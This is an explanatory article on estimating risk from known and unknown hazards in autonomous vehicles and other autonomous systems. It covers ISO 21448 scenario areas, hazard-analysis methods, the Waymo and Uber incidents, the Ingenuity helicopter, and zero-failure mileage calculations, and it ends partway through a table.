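# Known and unknown hazards in autonomous systems: estimating risk in operating conditions the designers did not anticipate

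## What known and unknown hazards are

An autonomous system is a machine that chooses its own actions without a person steering it from moment to moment. Driverless cars are the most familiar example, but drones, underwater vehicles and spacecraft can also work this way. Designers list the conditions they expect the machine to face, then build and test it against that list. In use, it also encounters conditions that are not on the list. Estimating how much harm those conditions could cause is a branch of safety engineering, and it is difficult because the usual way to calculate risk starts with a list of what might go wrong.

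Two minor collisions in Phoenix, Arizona, illustrate the difficulty. On 11 December 2023, a tow truck was pulling a pickup truck backwards. The tow truck was driving straight in a central turning lane, and the pickup stuck out at an angle into the travel lane to its right. A car belonging to Waymo, a driverless taxi company, came up behind in that lane and hit the pickup with its front left side. The tow truck did not stop, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Waymo reported this sequence to the US road-safety regulator in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024). Both collisions happened at low relative speed and injured nobody.

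The pickup faced backwards, with its steerable wheels at the rear and turned well to one side, so it never lined up behind the tow truck as a towed vehicle normally does. According to Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024), this lasting misalignment caused the cars' software to mispredict the pickup's motion. All 444 vehicles running that software shared the flaw, and Waymo had updated them all by 12 January 2024. The regulator, NHTSA (2024), listed the recall under software.

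Waymo called the situation exceptionally rare but did not disclose whether its engineers had ever thought of it. Perhaps nobody at the company had imagined a pickup being towed at a constant angle. Perhaps the engineers had listed towed vehicles but did not know how the software would handle one like this. Or they may have considered this very case and judged it too rare or too mild to deal with first. Safety engineers have a name for each possibility, and each has a different remedy. The first calls for a wider search for hazards, the second for more testing, and the third for better judgement about what the company already knew.

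### Hazard, risk and the terms around them

A *hazard* is a potential source of physical harm to people. *Risk* is the probability of harm combined with its severity, and *residual risk* is the risk that remains after all protective measures have taken effect. Most of these terms come from two International Organization for Standardization (ISO) standards for road vehicles, ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (Putze, Westhofen and colleagues, 2023) traces how the definitions in the two standards depend on one another. In these definitions, harm means injury or damage to health, not damage to property, so the dents in Phoenix matter only because the same error might one day hurt someone.

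The *operational design domain* (ODD) is the set of conditions in which the developers designed the system to work, such as places, road types, weather, speeds and times of day. Hazards can occur well within the ODD. For example, an ODD of "city streets, dry or wet, up to 45 miles per hour" includes every strange thing that people do on such streets, such as towing a vehicle improperly.

A *scenario* is a short sequence of events, such as a pedestrian stepping out in front of a car, that engineers use as a unit for testing and counting. They write scenarios at different levels of detail. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (Birkemeyer, King and Schaefer, 2023) gives an example in which a car drives through a city at 20 to 60 km/h while a pedestrian crosses at 2 to 6 km/h; a test engineer then picks exact values from those ranges. The level of detail affects what counts as known. If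 a list contained "vehicle under tow ahead" with angles from zero to ten degrees, a pickup towed at thirty degrees would fit the description but fall outside the listed range.

A *triggering condition* is a feature of a scenario that sets off hazardous behaviour in the system. Putze and colleagues describe a car following a truck that has plates of ice on its roof. The car's sensors can only partly observe the load of a vehicle in front, a design weakness that is usually harmless. The ice is the triggering condition that activates this weakness. The hazardous behaviour is an omission, since the car fails to drop back, and the hazard is the short gap to the truck. Harm follows only if the ice comes off and the car or someone nearby cannot avoid the consequences.

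Each link in that chain has its own probability, so risk estimates for such systems involve several factors. ISO 26262 splits risk into severity, exposure (how often the vehicle is in a situation where the hazard can hurt someone) and controllability (how well the people involved can still avoid the harm). ISO 21448 adds a fourth factor, the probability of meeting the triggering condition. For Phoenix, Waymo rated that probability extremely low and the severity low.

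The definition of "hazard" in ISO 21448 is circular. It relies on "hazardous behaviour", a term that neither standard defines, and the diagrams in ISO 21448 explain hazardous behaviour in terms of hazards. Putze and colleagues avoid this by starting from harm, which has a clear meaning, and defining the other terms from it. They also do not class a collision as a hazard, although examples in the standard do. This matters when comparing risk estimates, because two developers can both follow ISO 21448 and still report different numbers of hazards for the same vehicle if they mean different things by "hazard".

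### Known unknowns, unknown unknowns and misjudged risks

A *known unknown* is a hazard or condition that the designers have listed but whose frequency or effect is uncertain. An *unknown unknown* is one they have not listed. Engineers had been using these phrases for more than thirty years when Donald Rumsfeld, then US Secretary of Defense, made them famous at a press briefing in February 2002.

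The distinction between known and unknown hazards came out of arguments about the cost of weapons programmes. In 1968 Hudson Drake of North American Rockwell, an aerospace manufacturer, took part in an industry study of why these programmes overran their budgets. According to the OSD Historical Office, the history office of the US Secretary of Defense, Drake separated the technical problems that a contractor was aware of, whose cost it could estimate quite precisely, from "unanticipated unknowns", whose cost nobody could estimate. For example, ordinary carbon or steel brakes proved inadequate for the C-5A transport aircraft, and the programme had to develop new ones from beryllium. Every project in the study had needed substantial technical revision during development, so a planner could be nearly certain that unexpected problems would arise without being able to identify any of them in advance.

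The modern wording was in use at the same time. In 1968, Lieutenant General William Bunker divided the technical problems of weapons development into known unknowns and unknown unknowns. Lighter (2011), in *unknown unknowns*, a post to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, found "unknown unknowns" in US Senate hearings of 1969. People were already shortening it to "unk-unk" by then.

In 1979, Elio D'Appolonia, a consulting engineer, applied the distinction to physical safety when he testified about mine waste impoundments at British Columbia's public inquiry into uranium mining. He told the commissioners that ground conditions always pose unknowns, and that some come to light only during construction or operation, when they can damage the structure and endanger the public. He defined known unknowns as conditions that engineers could foresee but could not quantify from past experience,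 and unknown unknowns as conditions that neither prior experience nor theory would suggest. He thought unknown unknowns were potentially the greater risk for that reason. Donald Shields, a retired engineer who had heard the testimony, quoted it in Geotechnical News (2015) and believed that D'Appolonia had originated the idea, but the American examples predate the testimony by eleven years.

D'Appolonia's definition is stricter than the one given above, because it covers only things that nobody could have anticipated. The definition based on the designers' list also covers the many conditions that the designers left out but someone else could have anticipated. This looser definition is easier to use because an auditor can check whether a condition was on the list. People tend to claim that nobody could have foreseen a condition after it has caused an accident, and others can rarely test that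 claim.

Some dangerous conditions fit neither term. An *underappreciated risk* is one that someone had identified but judged much smaller than it was. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, an analysis by Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett from NASA's safety office and its contractors, groups these risks with unknown ones because both are missing from the calculated total. Analysts calculate that total by adding up the contributions of the scenarios they have listed, so a scenario they greatly underestimate adds almost as little as one they leave out. The paper classes both fatal Space Shuttle accidents as underappreciated, not unknown.

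Brainstorming doesn't help with a hazard that an organisation has already documented. The organisation needs a reason to reconsider its earlier judgement of the hazard, and a run of successes tends to remove that reason. If Waymo's engineers had considered off-angle towing and ranked it low, the Phoenix case belongs in this class, and the ranking may have been defensible given how little damage resulted.

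### A system that works as built and is still unsafe

Car makers long concentrated on hazards caused by failures, such as a broken sensor, a shorted wire, or a program that departs from its specification. ISO 26262 covers these hazards under the name of functional safety. Driverless vehicles revealed a gap in the standard, because a car can work exactly as specified and still drive into a truck.

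ISO 21448, published in June 2022 after a preliminary version in 2019, addresses that gap by covering the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF). *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) describes it as a complement to ISO 26262 that keeps the older standard's definitions of risk and safety and adds two kinds of cause. One is an incomplete requirement, where nobody specified what the car should do. The other is a technical limitation, where the specification was right but the sensors or software cannot meet it in every circumstance. Machine-learning components are hard to assess under ISO 26262 because nobody fully specifies what a trained network should output. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023), which models errors in AI-based driving systems, notes that ISO 26262 covers such weaknesses insufficiently, while ISO 21448 includes them explicitly.

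The Phoenix collisions seem to fall under ISO 21448, because any car running that software could have made the same wrong prediction and Waymo described no broken part. However, Waymo entered "not reported" in the field for the cause, so it is unclear whether the software breached its own specification.

ISO 21448 also has legal weight. The United Nations regulation on automated lane-keeping systems requires assessors to be competent in the standard, and German rules accept compliance with it as sufficient evidence of a state-of-the-art safety assessment, as Putze and colleagues explain.

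The standard sorts scenarios into four areas, according to whether the developer knows of them and whether they lead to hazardous behaviour:

| | Hazardous | Not hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Area 2 | Area 1 |
| **Unknown** | Area 3 | Area 4 |

The central aim is to shrink area 3, the unknown and hazardous scenarios. Discovering a scenario moves it from area 3 to area 2, and a successful fix moves it to area 1. If nobody had identified off-angle towing beforehand, it was in area 3 until 11 December 2023, in area 2 for the following weeks, and in area 1 once the cars had their new software, provided that the fix works. Scenarios can also move back. "Hazardous" describes how a particular version of a system behaves in a scenario, so an update that changes the behaviour can make a harmless scenario hazardous again.

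The two hazardous areas require different evidence. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) explains that developers must evaluate the risk of each known scenario explicitly and show by statistical testing that the risk from unknown scenarios is low enough. The standard calls the required amount of statistical evidence a validation target and derives it from the level of harm that counts as acceptable. The paper also cautions that the size of an area in the diagram represents the number of scenarios in it, not their risk.

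A hypothetical example shows how much the number of scenarios can differ from the risk they pose. Suppose area 3 holds 1,000 scenarios that each occur once per billion miles, and one more that occurs once per 100,000 miles. A team that finds and fixes 900 of the rare scenarios has removed about 90% of the scenarios in the area, but only 0.9 dangerous encounters per million miles. The single common scenario still produces ten per million miles, and the difference in risk is even larger if it also tends to cause more severe injuries. The number of new scenarios a developer's engineers discovered last year therefore reflects their effort, while the reduction in risk depends on how often those scenarios occur and how severe the harm is.

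Birkemeyer and colleagues point out that the standard also has no metric for the number of hazardous scenarios or their probability of occurring, and instead suggests sixteen methods for evaluating residual risk. The developer must therefore choose a method, and the assessor must decide whether that choice was reasonable.

### Unknown to whom

"Unknown" always needs a second term. The driver of a tow truck would recognise at once how a badly rigged pickup trails behind; a software engineer who has never towed anything might not. Madala and Do, in *Resolving Confusion of Unknowns in Autonomous Vehicles*, a conference paper of 2021, extend this relativity from people to machines. They distinguish what is unknown to the engineers, to the vehicle as a whole, and to a single machine-learning model inside it. (Speaking of a machine's knowledge is shorthand here for what its training and programming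 equip it to handle.)

Their example of a hazard unknown to the engineers is a pedestrian in a reflective costume. Nobody on the team had seen one, so nobody considered how the sensors would register it. The example of a hazard unknown to the vehicle is snow in a region where it seldom falls. The engineers know that snow exists but left it out of the training because it was unlikely, so the car has no means of dealing with it. The example of a hazard unknown to a machine-learning model is a kind of clothing absent from the pictures used to train it to detect pedestrians. The model may miss people who wear it.

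When a model fails to detect a pedestrian, another sensor may still detect them, so the vehicle as a whole need not fail. It can still fail if its software gives the camera priority over the lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) and discards the lidar's correct reading. Machine-learning models also generalise, so a car may cope well with a situation that none of its engineers thought of. Such a situation belongs in area 4, which covers situations that are unknown and harmless.

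Madala and Do also describe a fourth combination, the "unknown known", which is something a person knows but overlooks. In their example, engineers know that pedestrians differ in race but assume that the detector works equally well for everyone and never check. This is close to an underappreciated risk, except that the engineers never considered the risk, so they made no estimate that could be too low.

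The paper uses one imagined car and doesn't measure how often the three viewpoints diverge, but its practical point holds without those measurements. An engineering review examines what people have thought of, and a test on unfamiliar images examines one model, so neither establishes what the assembled vehicle will do on the road. In Phoenix, the model at fault was the one that predicted motion, which implies that the cars had detected the pickup. They could have passed a test of object detection alone in that scene.

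From here on, "unknown" without further qualification means missing from the designers' list.

### Chance variation and lack of knowledge

Even a complete list of hazards would leave uncertainty about when each one will occur. Researchers call this chance variation aleatoric uncertainty and distinguish it from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge. *Uncertainty in autonomous systems, part 1*, from Germany's Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems, classes human behaviour as aleatoric and notes that further effort can in principle reduce epistemic uncertainty. It also describes three levels of ignorance: a developer may know that something is missing, be unaware of the gap, or have no way of becoming aware of it. The first level covers known unknowns, and the other two cover unknown unknowns.

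A hypothetical fleet of driverless vans covers 10 million miles a year. Its operator has set a target of at most one serious-injury crash per 10 million miles.

Suppose the vans meet a car on the wrong side of the road 40 times in a year, a rate of four per million miles. If the encounters are independent and traffic stays much the same, chance alone will move the yearly count by about six either way (the square root of 40), so the estimate has an uncertainty of roughly 16 per cent. Ten years of such driving would reduce that to 5 per cent. More miles reliably make the estimate more precise, which makes chance variation easy to express as a frequency.

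The calculation needs a category to count, repeated opportunities for it to occur, and conditions stable enough for the past to predict the future. An unlisted condition has no category, so nobody counts it. Its absence from the records is no evidence that it did not occur, since the vans may have passed it a dozen times without anyone labelling it. Driving more miles under the same labels does not help by itself, because somebody first has to notice the condition and name it. With further assumptions, statisticians can estimate the total probability of everything not yet seen, but such an estimate does not identify any one condition or show how severe it would be.

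Even after a hazard has been identified, its rate can remain uncertain. Waymo's vehicles had driven a little over 10 million miles without a human driver by February 2024. The two collisions in Phoenix involved the same pickup within minutes, so they count as one independent episode. One episode in 10 million miles is compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a true rate between about one in 1.8 million miles and one in 400 million. Even this range understates the uncertainty, because the category "pickup under tow at a standing angle" was chosen only after the collisions had drawn attention to it.

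## Describe the operating conditions and list the hazards

The example fleet's engineers have to choose their categories before the vans start driving. They first write down the conditions in which the vans will work. They then derive hazards from those conditions and look for road conditions that could trigger them, recording their assumptions as they go.

### The ODD as attributes with ranges

"City streets in reasonable weather" is too vague to test against. In ISO 34503, ISO (2023) sets out a hierarchy of attributes for describing an ODD and a format for writing the description. Shakeri, in *Defining OD and Specifying ODDs*, shows the top level: scenery (such as zones and junctions), environmental conditions (such as weather and illumination) and dynamic elements (other traffic and the vehicle itself). Engineers subdivide these until they reach something that takes a value. Part of the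 specification for the example fleet might look like this:

| Attribute | Permitted range |
|---|---|
| Speed limit | Up to 45 mph |
| Junctions | Traffic lights or stop signs; no roundabouts |
| Rain | Up to 10 mm per hour |
| Snow or ice on the road | None |
| Light | Daylight, or night with street lighting |
| Other road users | Cars, trucks, buses, cyclists, pedestrians |

ASAM (2025), an automotive standards association, released a machine-readable format called OpenODD in April 2025. In a concept paper, ASAM requires the format's attributes to be measurable and verifiable. "Up to 10 mm per hour" meets that requirement, while "moderate rain" does not, because a rain gauge can show whether a test fell within the numerical limit.

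The specification also needs a rule for conditions it does not mention. *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025), which proposes extending the ODD to farm machinery, describes two options in OpenODD. Restrictive mode places any unspecified condition outside the ODD, while permissive mode places it inside. The engineer can choose one mode for the whole document or set it separately for each attribute.

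Restrictive mode excludes every unknown unknown from the ODD on paper, but a van can still encounter those conditions on the road. If a pickup being towed at an angle appears in front of a van whose ODD excludes it, the exclusion protects people only if the van can detect that it has left its ODD. Permissive mode has the advantage of making it explicit that the developer has accepted conditions it has not examined.

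Even a thorough ODD doesn't specify what the vehicle should do. The table above lists pedestrians as permitted road users, for example, but doesn't specify whether a programmer should expect them to cross between junctions. *From Operational Design Domain to Action* (2026) identifies this gap and proposes a list of 21 driving behaviours, which engineers can combine with the ODD's attributes to generate families of scenarios. For ships, Rødseth and colleagues define an "operational envelope" that adds the human operators' capabilities and the fallbacks to the description of the conditions, as *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) reports.

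### Hazards from functions and hazards from losses

In a *hazard and operability study* (HAZOP), the analyst applies guide words such as "no", "less" and "more" to each intended function of the system and asks whether each resulting deviation could hurt someone. *STEAM & MoSAFE* applies the method to braking for a stationary vehicle ahead. "No" means an interruption in braking and "less" means insufficient braking, and either can cause the car to hit the vehicle in front. "More" means unnecessarily hard braking, which can cause a car behind to hit the braking car.

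A hazard's size and duration also matter. A car that misses an obstacle in one camera frame can still brake harder a moment later, but if it keeps missing the obstacle, it may not have enough distance left to stop. A usable entry for "insufficient braking" therefore also states how much braking is missing, for how long, and at what distance from the obstacle.

*System-theoretic process analysis* (STPA) starts from the other end, with the losses that the developer wants to prevent. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, explain that the method assumes accidents can also come from unsafe interactions between components, even when none of them has failed. The analyst defines the losses and hazards, draws the system as a set of controllers that issue commands and receive feedback, identifies the commands that could be unsafe, and then looks for reasons why a controller might issue them.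 *Applying Systems Thinking to System Safety Requirements* lists four ways for a command to be unsafe:

- The controller does not give a command that safety requires.
- It gives a command that is unsafe.
- It gives a potentially safe command too early or too late.
- It stops the command too soon or applies it for too long.

The loss of the Mars Polar Lander shows what this analysis adds to a search for broken parts, since no part had broken. The lander's software had to shut down the descent engines at touchdown, which it detected with sensors in the legs. When the legs unfolded during the descent, the sensors produced a false signal, and the software shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface. Engineers expected the noise, but the software requirements omitted it. Thomas (2024), in *STPA Introduction*, traces the accident from the unsafe command, "disable thrusters while the spacecraft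 is in the air", back to the software's wrong estimate that the craft had landed, and from there to the vibrating legs.

HAZOP suits a team that already has a list of functions, because its guide words are easy to apply and produce entries quickly. STPA can begin with only a concept, and it treats software and human operators as part of the system. HAZOP can also find hazards that involve no failure, so the choice between the two is less stark than some teaching material implies. A presentation published by INCOSE, a society of systems engineers, lists HAZOP among the methods for scenarios that involve failures, but the car in the braking example above could brake too little while working correctly.

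Leveson and Thomas make a much stronger claim for STPA. They write that in every comparison it found all the causes that older methods found and many more, at lower cost. In some cases the organisers had concealed an accident from the analysts, and only STPA found its cause. These blind comparisons are the most persuasive part, but Leveson and Thomas are leading advocates of the method, and the evidence they cite is presentations at workshops devoted to it. The comparisons also don't show how many causes both methods missed. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) lists a way to review scenarios for completeness and find gaps as one goal of a newer, more formal procedure, which suggests that the original left much to the analyst's imagination. A small team could sensibly run HAZOP on every function and use STPA only where several controllers share a job, such as a van and its remote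 operator.

### From triggering condition to harm

ISO 21448 has engineers identify hazardous behaviour first, without regard to its causes, and then look for triggering conditions. *STEAM & MoSAFE* offers a way to narrow that search by sorting the features of a scene by their effects. An obstacle's colour affects the camera image but not the force of a collision, road grip affects the collision but not the image, and the obstacle's presence affects both. Only features that affect the system's inputs can be triggering conditions, so engineers can leave road grip out of the search for a car that relies on a camera.

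Fraunhofer IKS's *Searching for the unknown* describes a software tool under development that models a vehicle's components and calculates how uncertainty in one spreads to the others. The tool is meant to flag situations with many possible outcomes, but the institute cautions that high uncertainty does not always mean the vehicle will make a mistake.

The truck with ice on its roof, which Putze and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) use as their example, contains two chains of events:

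| | Following the truck | Avoiding the ice |
|---|---|---|
| Weakness in the design | Sensors can only partly observe the load | The specified evasive manoeuvre is inadequate |
| Triggering condition | Ice plates lie on the truck's roof | Ice plates fall from the truck |
| Hazardous behaviour | The car does not adjust its distance | The car swerves in a dangerous way |
| Hazardous event | The ice starts to fall while the car is too close | The car swerves with another vehicle alongside |
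| Harm | Ice hits the car and injures its passengers | The collision injures people in either vehicle |

The second chain is easy to miss because evasive action normally makes people safer. A team that identified only "the car follows too closely" as a hazard would correct the following distance but not the swerve.

To turn the table into a number, an analyst multiplies along each chain and adds the results. Putze and colleagues write this as an upper limit on the probability of harm:

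P(harm) ≤ sum over all chains of P(trigger) × P(behaviour, given trigger) × P(event, given both) × P(harm, given all three)

The example vans' ODD rules out ice on the road, but a truck that stood outside overnight can carry ice on its roof onto a clear street. Suppose, with invented figures, that the vans come up behind such a truck 2,000 times a year and never drop back, that the ice falls once in 1,000 encounters, and that one fall in 50 causes a serious injury. The first chain then contributes 2,000 × 1 × 0.001 × 0.02 = 0.04 serious injuries a year. In the second chain, the ice falls twice a year, the van swerves dangerously half the time, another vehicle is alongside in one case in five, and one in ten of those cases causes a serious injury, which adds 0.02. The total is 0.06 a year, or one serious injury in about 17 years.

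Two things limit how far this sum can be trusted. Its probabilities depend on the vehicle's own choices, since a car that uses highways more often meets more trucks. More seriously, the sum is an upper limit only if every injury arises through a chain the analyst has identified. A missing chain adds zero to the sum, so the actual risk can exceed it.

### Why the list stays incomplete

No team can close that gap by working through every case, because there are too many. An ODD with 15 attributes, each limited to four values (such as none, light, moderate and heavy for rain), has 4^15, or about 1.07 billion, combinations. A simulator running one test per second would need 34 years to get through them. Adding one more four-value attribute, for the angle of a towed vehicle, would raise the total to 4.3 billion. Real ODDs have more attributes, many of which vary continuously, and the count leaves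 out the order in which things happen.

*Pairwise testing* reduces the number of test cases by covering pairs of values instead of complete combinations. The tester chooses cases so that every value of each attribute appears at least once with every value of each other attribute. Fifteen attributes with four values each form 105 pairs, and each pair has 16 combinations of values, for a total of 1,680. One test case covers 105 of these, so the tester needs at least 16 cases, and in practice a few dozen are enough.

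Pairwise testing is a good way to reduce the number of tests if most dangerous behaviour depends on one condition or on two together, but it gives little assurance about behaviour that depends on three or more. Thirty tests can include at most 47% of the three-way combinations and 12% of the four-way ones. The falling ice hazard requires a truck ahead, ice on its roof, something to loosen the ice and a short gap, so a pairwise set could easily miss it. The method also gives common and rare combinations equal weight, which makes it a poor guide to risk. Measuring how much of the ODD a test set covers requires other metrics. Above all, pairwise testing combines only attributes that somebody has listed, so if the angle of a towed vehicle is not among the 15, none of the billion combinations includes it.

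Listed elements can also combine to create a hazard that nobody specified. Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025), in *What's Really Different with AI?*, give a hypothetical example of a street whose ODD includes parked vehicles and pedestrians but not the hidden space between two parked vehicles, where a pedestrian may be about to step out. They propose including hidden areas in the vehicle's model of its surroundings and requiring the vehicle to respond to pedestrians who may be there.

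### A pedestrian away from the crosswalk

Some omissions involve common situations. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber's self-driving unit killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The road was dry and had street lighting, but no crosswalk at that point. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), gives a timeline from the car's data.

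The car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, about 350 feet away. Over the next four seconds the software switched several times between classifying her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. It never classified her as a pedestrian. Each switch discarded the record of her earlier positions, so the software kept treating her as a new object that was standing still or, at times, travelling along the neighbouring lane. It did not place her fully in the car's path until 1.2 seconds before impact. The software then held back braking for one second, a delay Uber had added because it was concerned about false alarms, and the car hit her at 39 mph.

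The investigators found that the design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". The software assigned a presumed goal of crossing to people near a crosswalk and no goal to people elsewhere. It could still have predicted a crossing from a person's movement, but only if it had continuously classified that person as a pedestrian. Leaving jaywalking out of the design therefore removed a safeguard in the situation where classification was least reliable.

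The NTSB found that the probable cause was the human operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's inadequate procedures for assessing safety risk as a contributing factor. Uber had also removed another layer of protection by switching off the car maker's emergency braking to avoid possible interference between radar signals.

Either method of hazard identification could have revealed this omission. Applying "no" to the function "predict where a pedestrian is going" gives a person with no predicted path. In STPA, the analyst would identify failing to brake with a person in the path as an unsafe command, then ask what could make the software estimate that a moving person was standing still. Although this is easy to write in hindsight, Uber's training already prepared its vehicle operators for people crossing away from crosswalks, a hazard the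 software design omitted. The operators told investigators that they occasionally encountered such people, and the test cars had covered that route about 50,000 times.

### Recording assumptions so that a breach shows

An assumption is useful later only if someone can tell when it has failed. Nolte and colleagues argue that developers should document their assumptions about the operating conditions and check them throughout the system's life. They also argue that evidence of an underestimated risk should lead to a new evaluation and, in severe cases, to grounding the fleet. For the example vans, one entry might be "a towed vehicle points in its direction of travel". The entry would list the software that relies on the assumption (motion prediction), the sign that it has failed (the two directions differ by more than ten degrees for two seconds) and the engineer who receives the alert.

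NASA's Mars helicopter, Ingenuity, shows both the value and the limits of identifying hazards in advance. The helicopter navigated by tracking features on the ground with a downward-facing camera, and its software assumed flat ground. In NASA's *Flight 9 Was a Nail-Biter, but Ingenuity Came Through With Flying Colors*, chief pilot Håvard Grip and a colleague explain how the team planned around that assumption in July 2021. The route dipped into an eroded crater, where slopes would cause errors in the estimated heading. The team simulated the flight, slowed the helicopter at the crucial point and chose a landing area with a radius of 50 metres. Ingenuity landed 47 metres from the centre, just inside the edge. A software update in November 2022 used elevation maps to correct the flat-ground assumption, as NASA's *Flight 34 Was Short But Significant* (2022) reports.

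The navigation system also depended on visible texture in the ground. Its designers built it for pbbly ground and at most five flights, but by the end of 2023 Ingenuity had made 70 and was crossing a region of smooth sand ripples. Engineers later told SpaceNews that navigation began to have problems on flight 70. On flight 71 it triggered an emergency landing, and the helicopter landed at a horizontal speed five times the design value. In a post on 10 January 2024, reproduced by Digital Trends (2024), NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) attributed the early landing to featureless terrain.

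Flight 72, a short vertical hop, followed eight days later. According to NASA JPL's *NASA Performs First Aircraft Accident Investigation on Another World* (2024), the navigation system ran out of features to track about 20 seconds after take-off. The helicopter probably hit a slope while moving sideways at high speed, and all four rotor blades snapped. The investigators had limited data. They called this the most likely of several scenarios and did not rule out earlier damage to the blades.

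Nobody was at risk, so this loss of equipment was not a hazard in the sense used here. It was also hardly an unknown unknown, because the team had already noticed the failed assumption and identified its cause. But the helicopter was by then standing among the ripples after its emergency landing, and any further flight had to start there. Spotting a failed assumption helps most when there is still a safe alternative. The team should have reconsidered texture when the mission went beyond its five planned flights, and the same applies to a van fleet that expands into a new district.

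### What somebody already knew

Tempe fits the management researcher Tyson Browning's argument in *Looking in the right places to identify "unknown unknowns" in projects* that many, perhaps most, of the surprises that upset projects were knowable in advance. His first reason is that investigations of disasters commonly find that someone in the organisation knew the crucial fact but it never reached the decision-makers. His second is that other surprises come from unforeseen interactions between things that everyone knew about.

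A reader of Browning's article objected that people tend to "predict the past", because once something has happened, it seems that anyone could have foreseen it. Browning accepted that this is a danger but replied that in many cases the facts were demonstrably knowable, because particular people knew them at the time. His reply holds for Tempe, where the operators' experience and the training predate the crash, and for Ingenuity's last flight, although there the knowledge had already reached the decision-makers. For the towed pickup in Phoenix, the public record does not show whether anyone knew the relevant facts beforehand.

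The reply is a much weaker answer to his second reason. Any one interaction between known elements is knowable, in that an engineer who thought of it could test it, but nobody can examine a billion of them. "Perhaps most" is also a guess. Investigators look for people who knew, and only after something has gone wrong, so their findings cannot show what share of all surprises somebody could have reported beforehand. Tempe and Ingenuity are well-documented accidents, not a random sample, so they support "many" at best.

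Even so, interviewing people costs little compared with driving millions of miles. Browning recommends long, open-ended interviews, independent reviews of plans, checklists drawn from past projects, and rewards for people who bring bad news. For the example fleet, the most useful interviews would be with test drivers, tow-truck operators, road crews and paramedics, who see odd situations every week. Uber's operators could mark unusual events on a tablet in the car. Such marks are useful when an engineer compares them with the hazard list every week and has the authority to add to it. Developers can also find hazards in recall notices. Since Waymo published its account of the Phoenix collisions, every other developer should have off-angle towing on its list.

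Browning has no firm rule for when to stop looking for risks, but he suggests that a team continue until a reasonable effort turns up nothing new. He also asks his students which of two similar projects is riskier, one with 100 identified risks or one with none. He writes that many executives wrongly choose the one with 100.

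## Set a risk target and calculate the evidence it requires

Once the example fleet's engineers have listed the hazards, they can estimate the risk, but they need an acceptance criterion to compare it with. This is the level of harm below which they consider the remaining risk reasonable. From it they derive the validation target, such as a number of miles that the vans must drive without a failure.

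### Grounds for accepting a risk

ISO 21448 lists four principles on which a developer can base the criterion. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) describes the data each principle requires.

The principle *at least as good as existing systems*, often called by its French acronym, GAMAB, compares a new system with the one it replaces. Suppose human drivers of similar vans have two serious-injury crashes per 10 million miles on the same streets. The principle would allow driverless vans the same rate, so the fleet's target of one crash per 10 million miles includes a safety factor of two. A *positive risk balance* requires the new system to prevent more harm than it introduces. If driverless vans prevented 15 injuries from speeding and caused five in ways that no human driver would, the balance would still be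 positive.

*As low as reasonably practicable* (ALARP) sets no numerical limit in advance. The developer keeps adding protective measures until the next one would cost far more than its benefit justifies, so a fleet that already meets a numerical target must still fix any hazard that is cheap to fix. *Minimal endogenous mortality* starts from the lowest natural death rate of any age group and requires a new technology to add very little to it. It limits each person's risk per year rather than per mile, so the risk to someone who lives beside the depot and meets the vans 50 times a day could exceed the limit even if the average resident's risk is well below it.

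Averages can also hide a danger to a small group. According to Putze and colleagues, ISO 21448 therefore also requires that no known scenario pose an unreasonable risk to specific road users. Vans that often failed to detect people in wheelchairs would not meet this requirement, even if they halved injuries overall.

The risk target depends as much on the comparison chosen as on the principle. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) uses a competent human driver or the existing system as the benchmark. A competent driver is safer than the average one, because the average includes drunk, distracted and tired drivers.

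### Aviation's limit of one in a billion

Civil aviation sets a much smaller number, requiring that a catastrophic failure condition occur less than once per billion flight hours, or 10^-9 per hour. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, aircraft systems accounted for roughly four accidents per 10 million flight hours, and regulators wanted fewer than one. They assumed that a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident and divided that limit equally among them, which gives one per billion hours for each.

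The familiar figure is thus a limit for one failure condition, not for the whole aircraft, and it depends on a count of hazards. If an aircraft had 300 such conditions, each could meet its limit while the total risk was three times the intended level.

The number is a long-run average. The US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance, *AC 25.1309-1B*, defines it as the number of times analysts predict the condition will occur over the operating life of all aircraft of the type, divided by their total flight hours. According to *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993), a rate of 10^-9 per hour gives a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years about a 10% chance of at least one such failure. The paper also points out that the requirement excluded software faults because the industry had no trusted way to estimate their probability.

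At an average of 25 mph, the example vans take 400,000 hours to cover 10 million miles. Their target therefore permits 2.5 serious-injury crashes per million hours, 25 times aviation's target rate for all aircraft systems together. The two rates are not directly comparable, since one airliner crash can kill hundreds of people.

### The zero-failure formula

If crashes occur independently and at a constant rate of r per mile, the number in n miles follows the Poisson distribution:

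P(k crashes in n miles) = e^(−rn) × (rn)^k / k!

With k = 0 this reduces to e^(−rn), the probability of no crash at all. The engineers want to drive so far that vans exactly at the limit would be unlikely to finish without a crash. For a confidence level C, they set that probability to 1 − C and solve for the distance:

e^(−rn) = 1 − C

n = −ln(1 − C) / r

At 95% confidence, −ln(0.05) is almost exactly 3. A limit of one crash per 10 million miles therefore requires 30 million miles without a serious-injury crash, which is three years of driving for the whole fleet. Other confidence levels change the distance considerably:

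| Confidence | −ln(1 − C) | Failure-free miles for the example fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 6.9 million |
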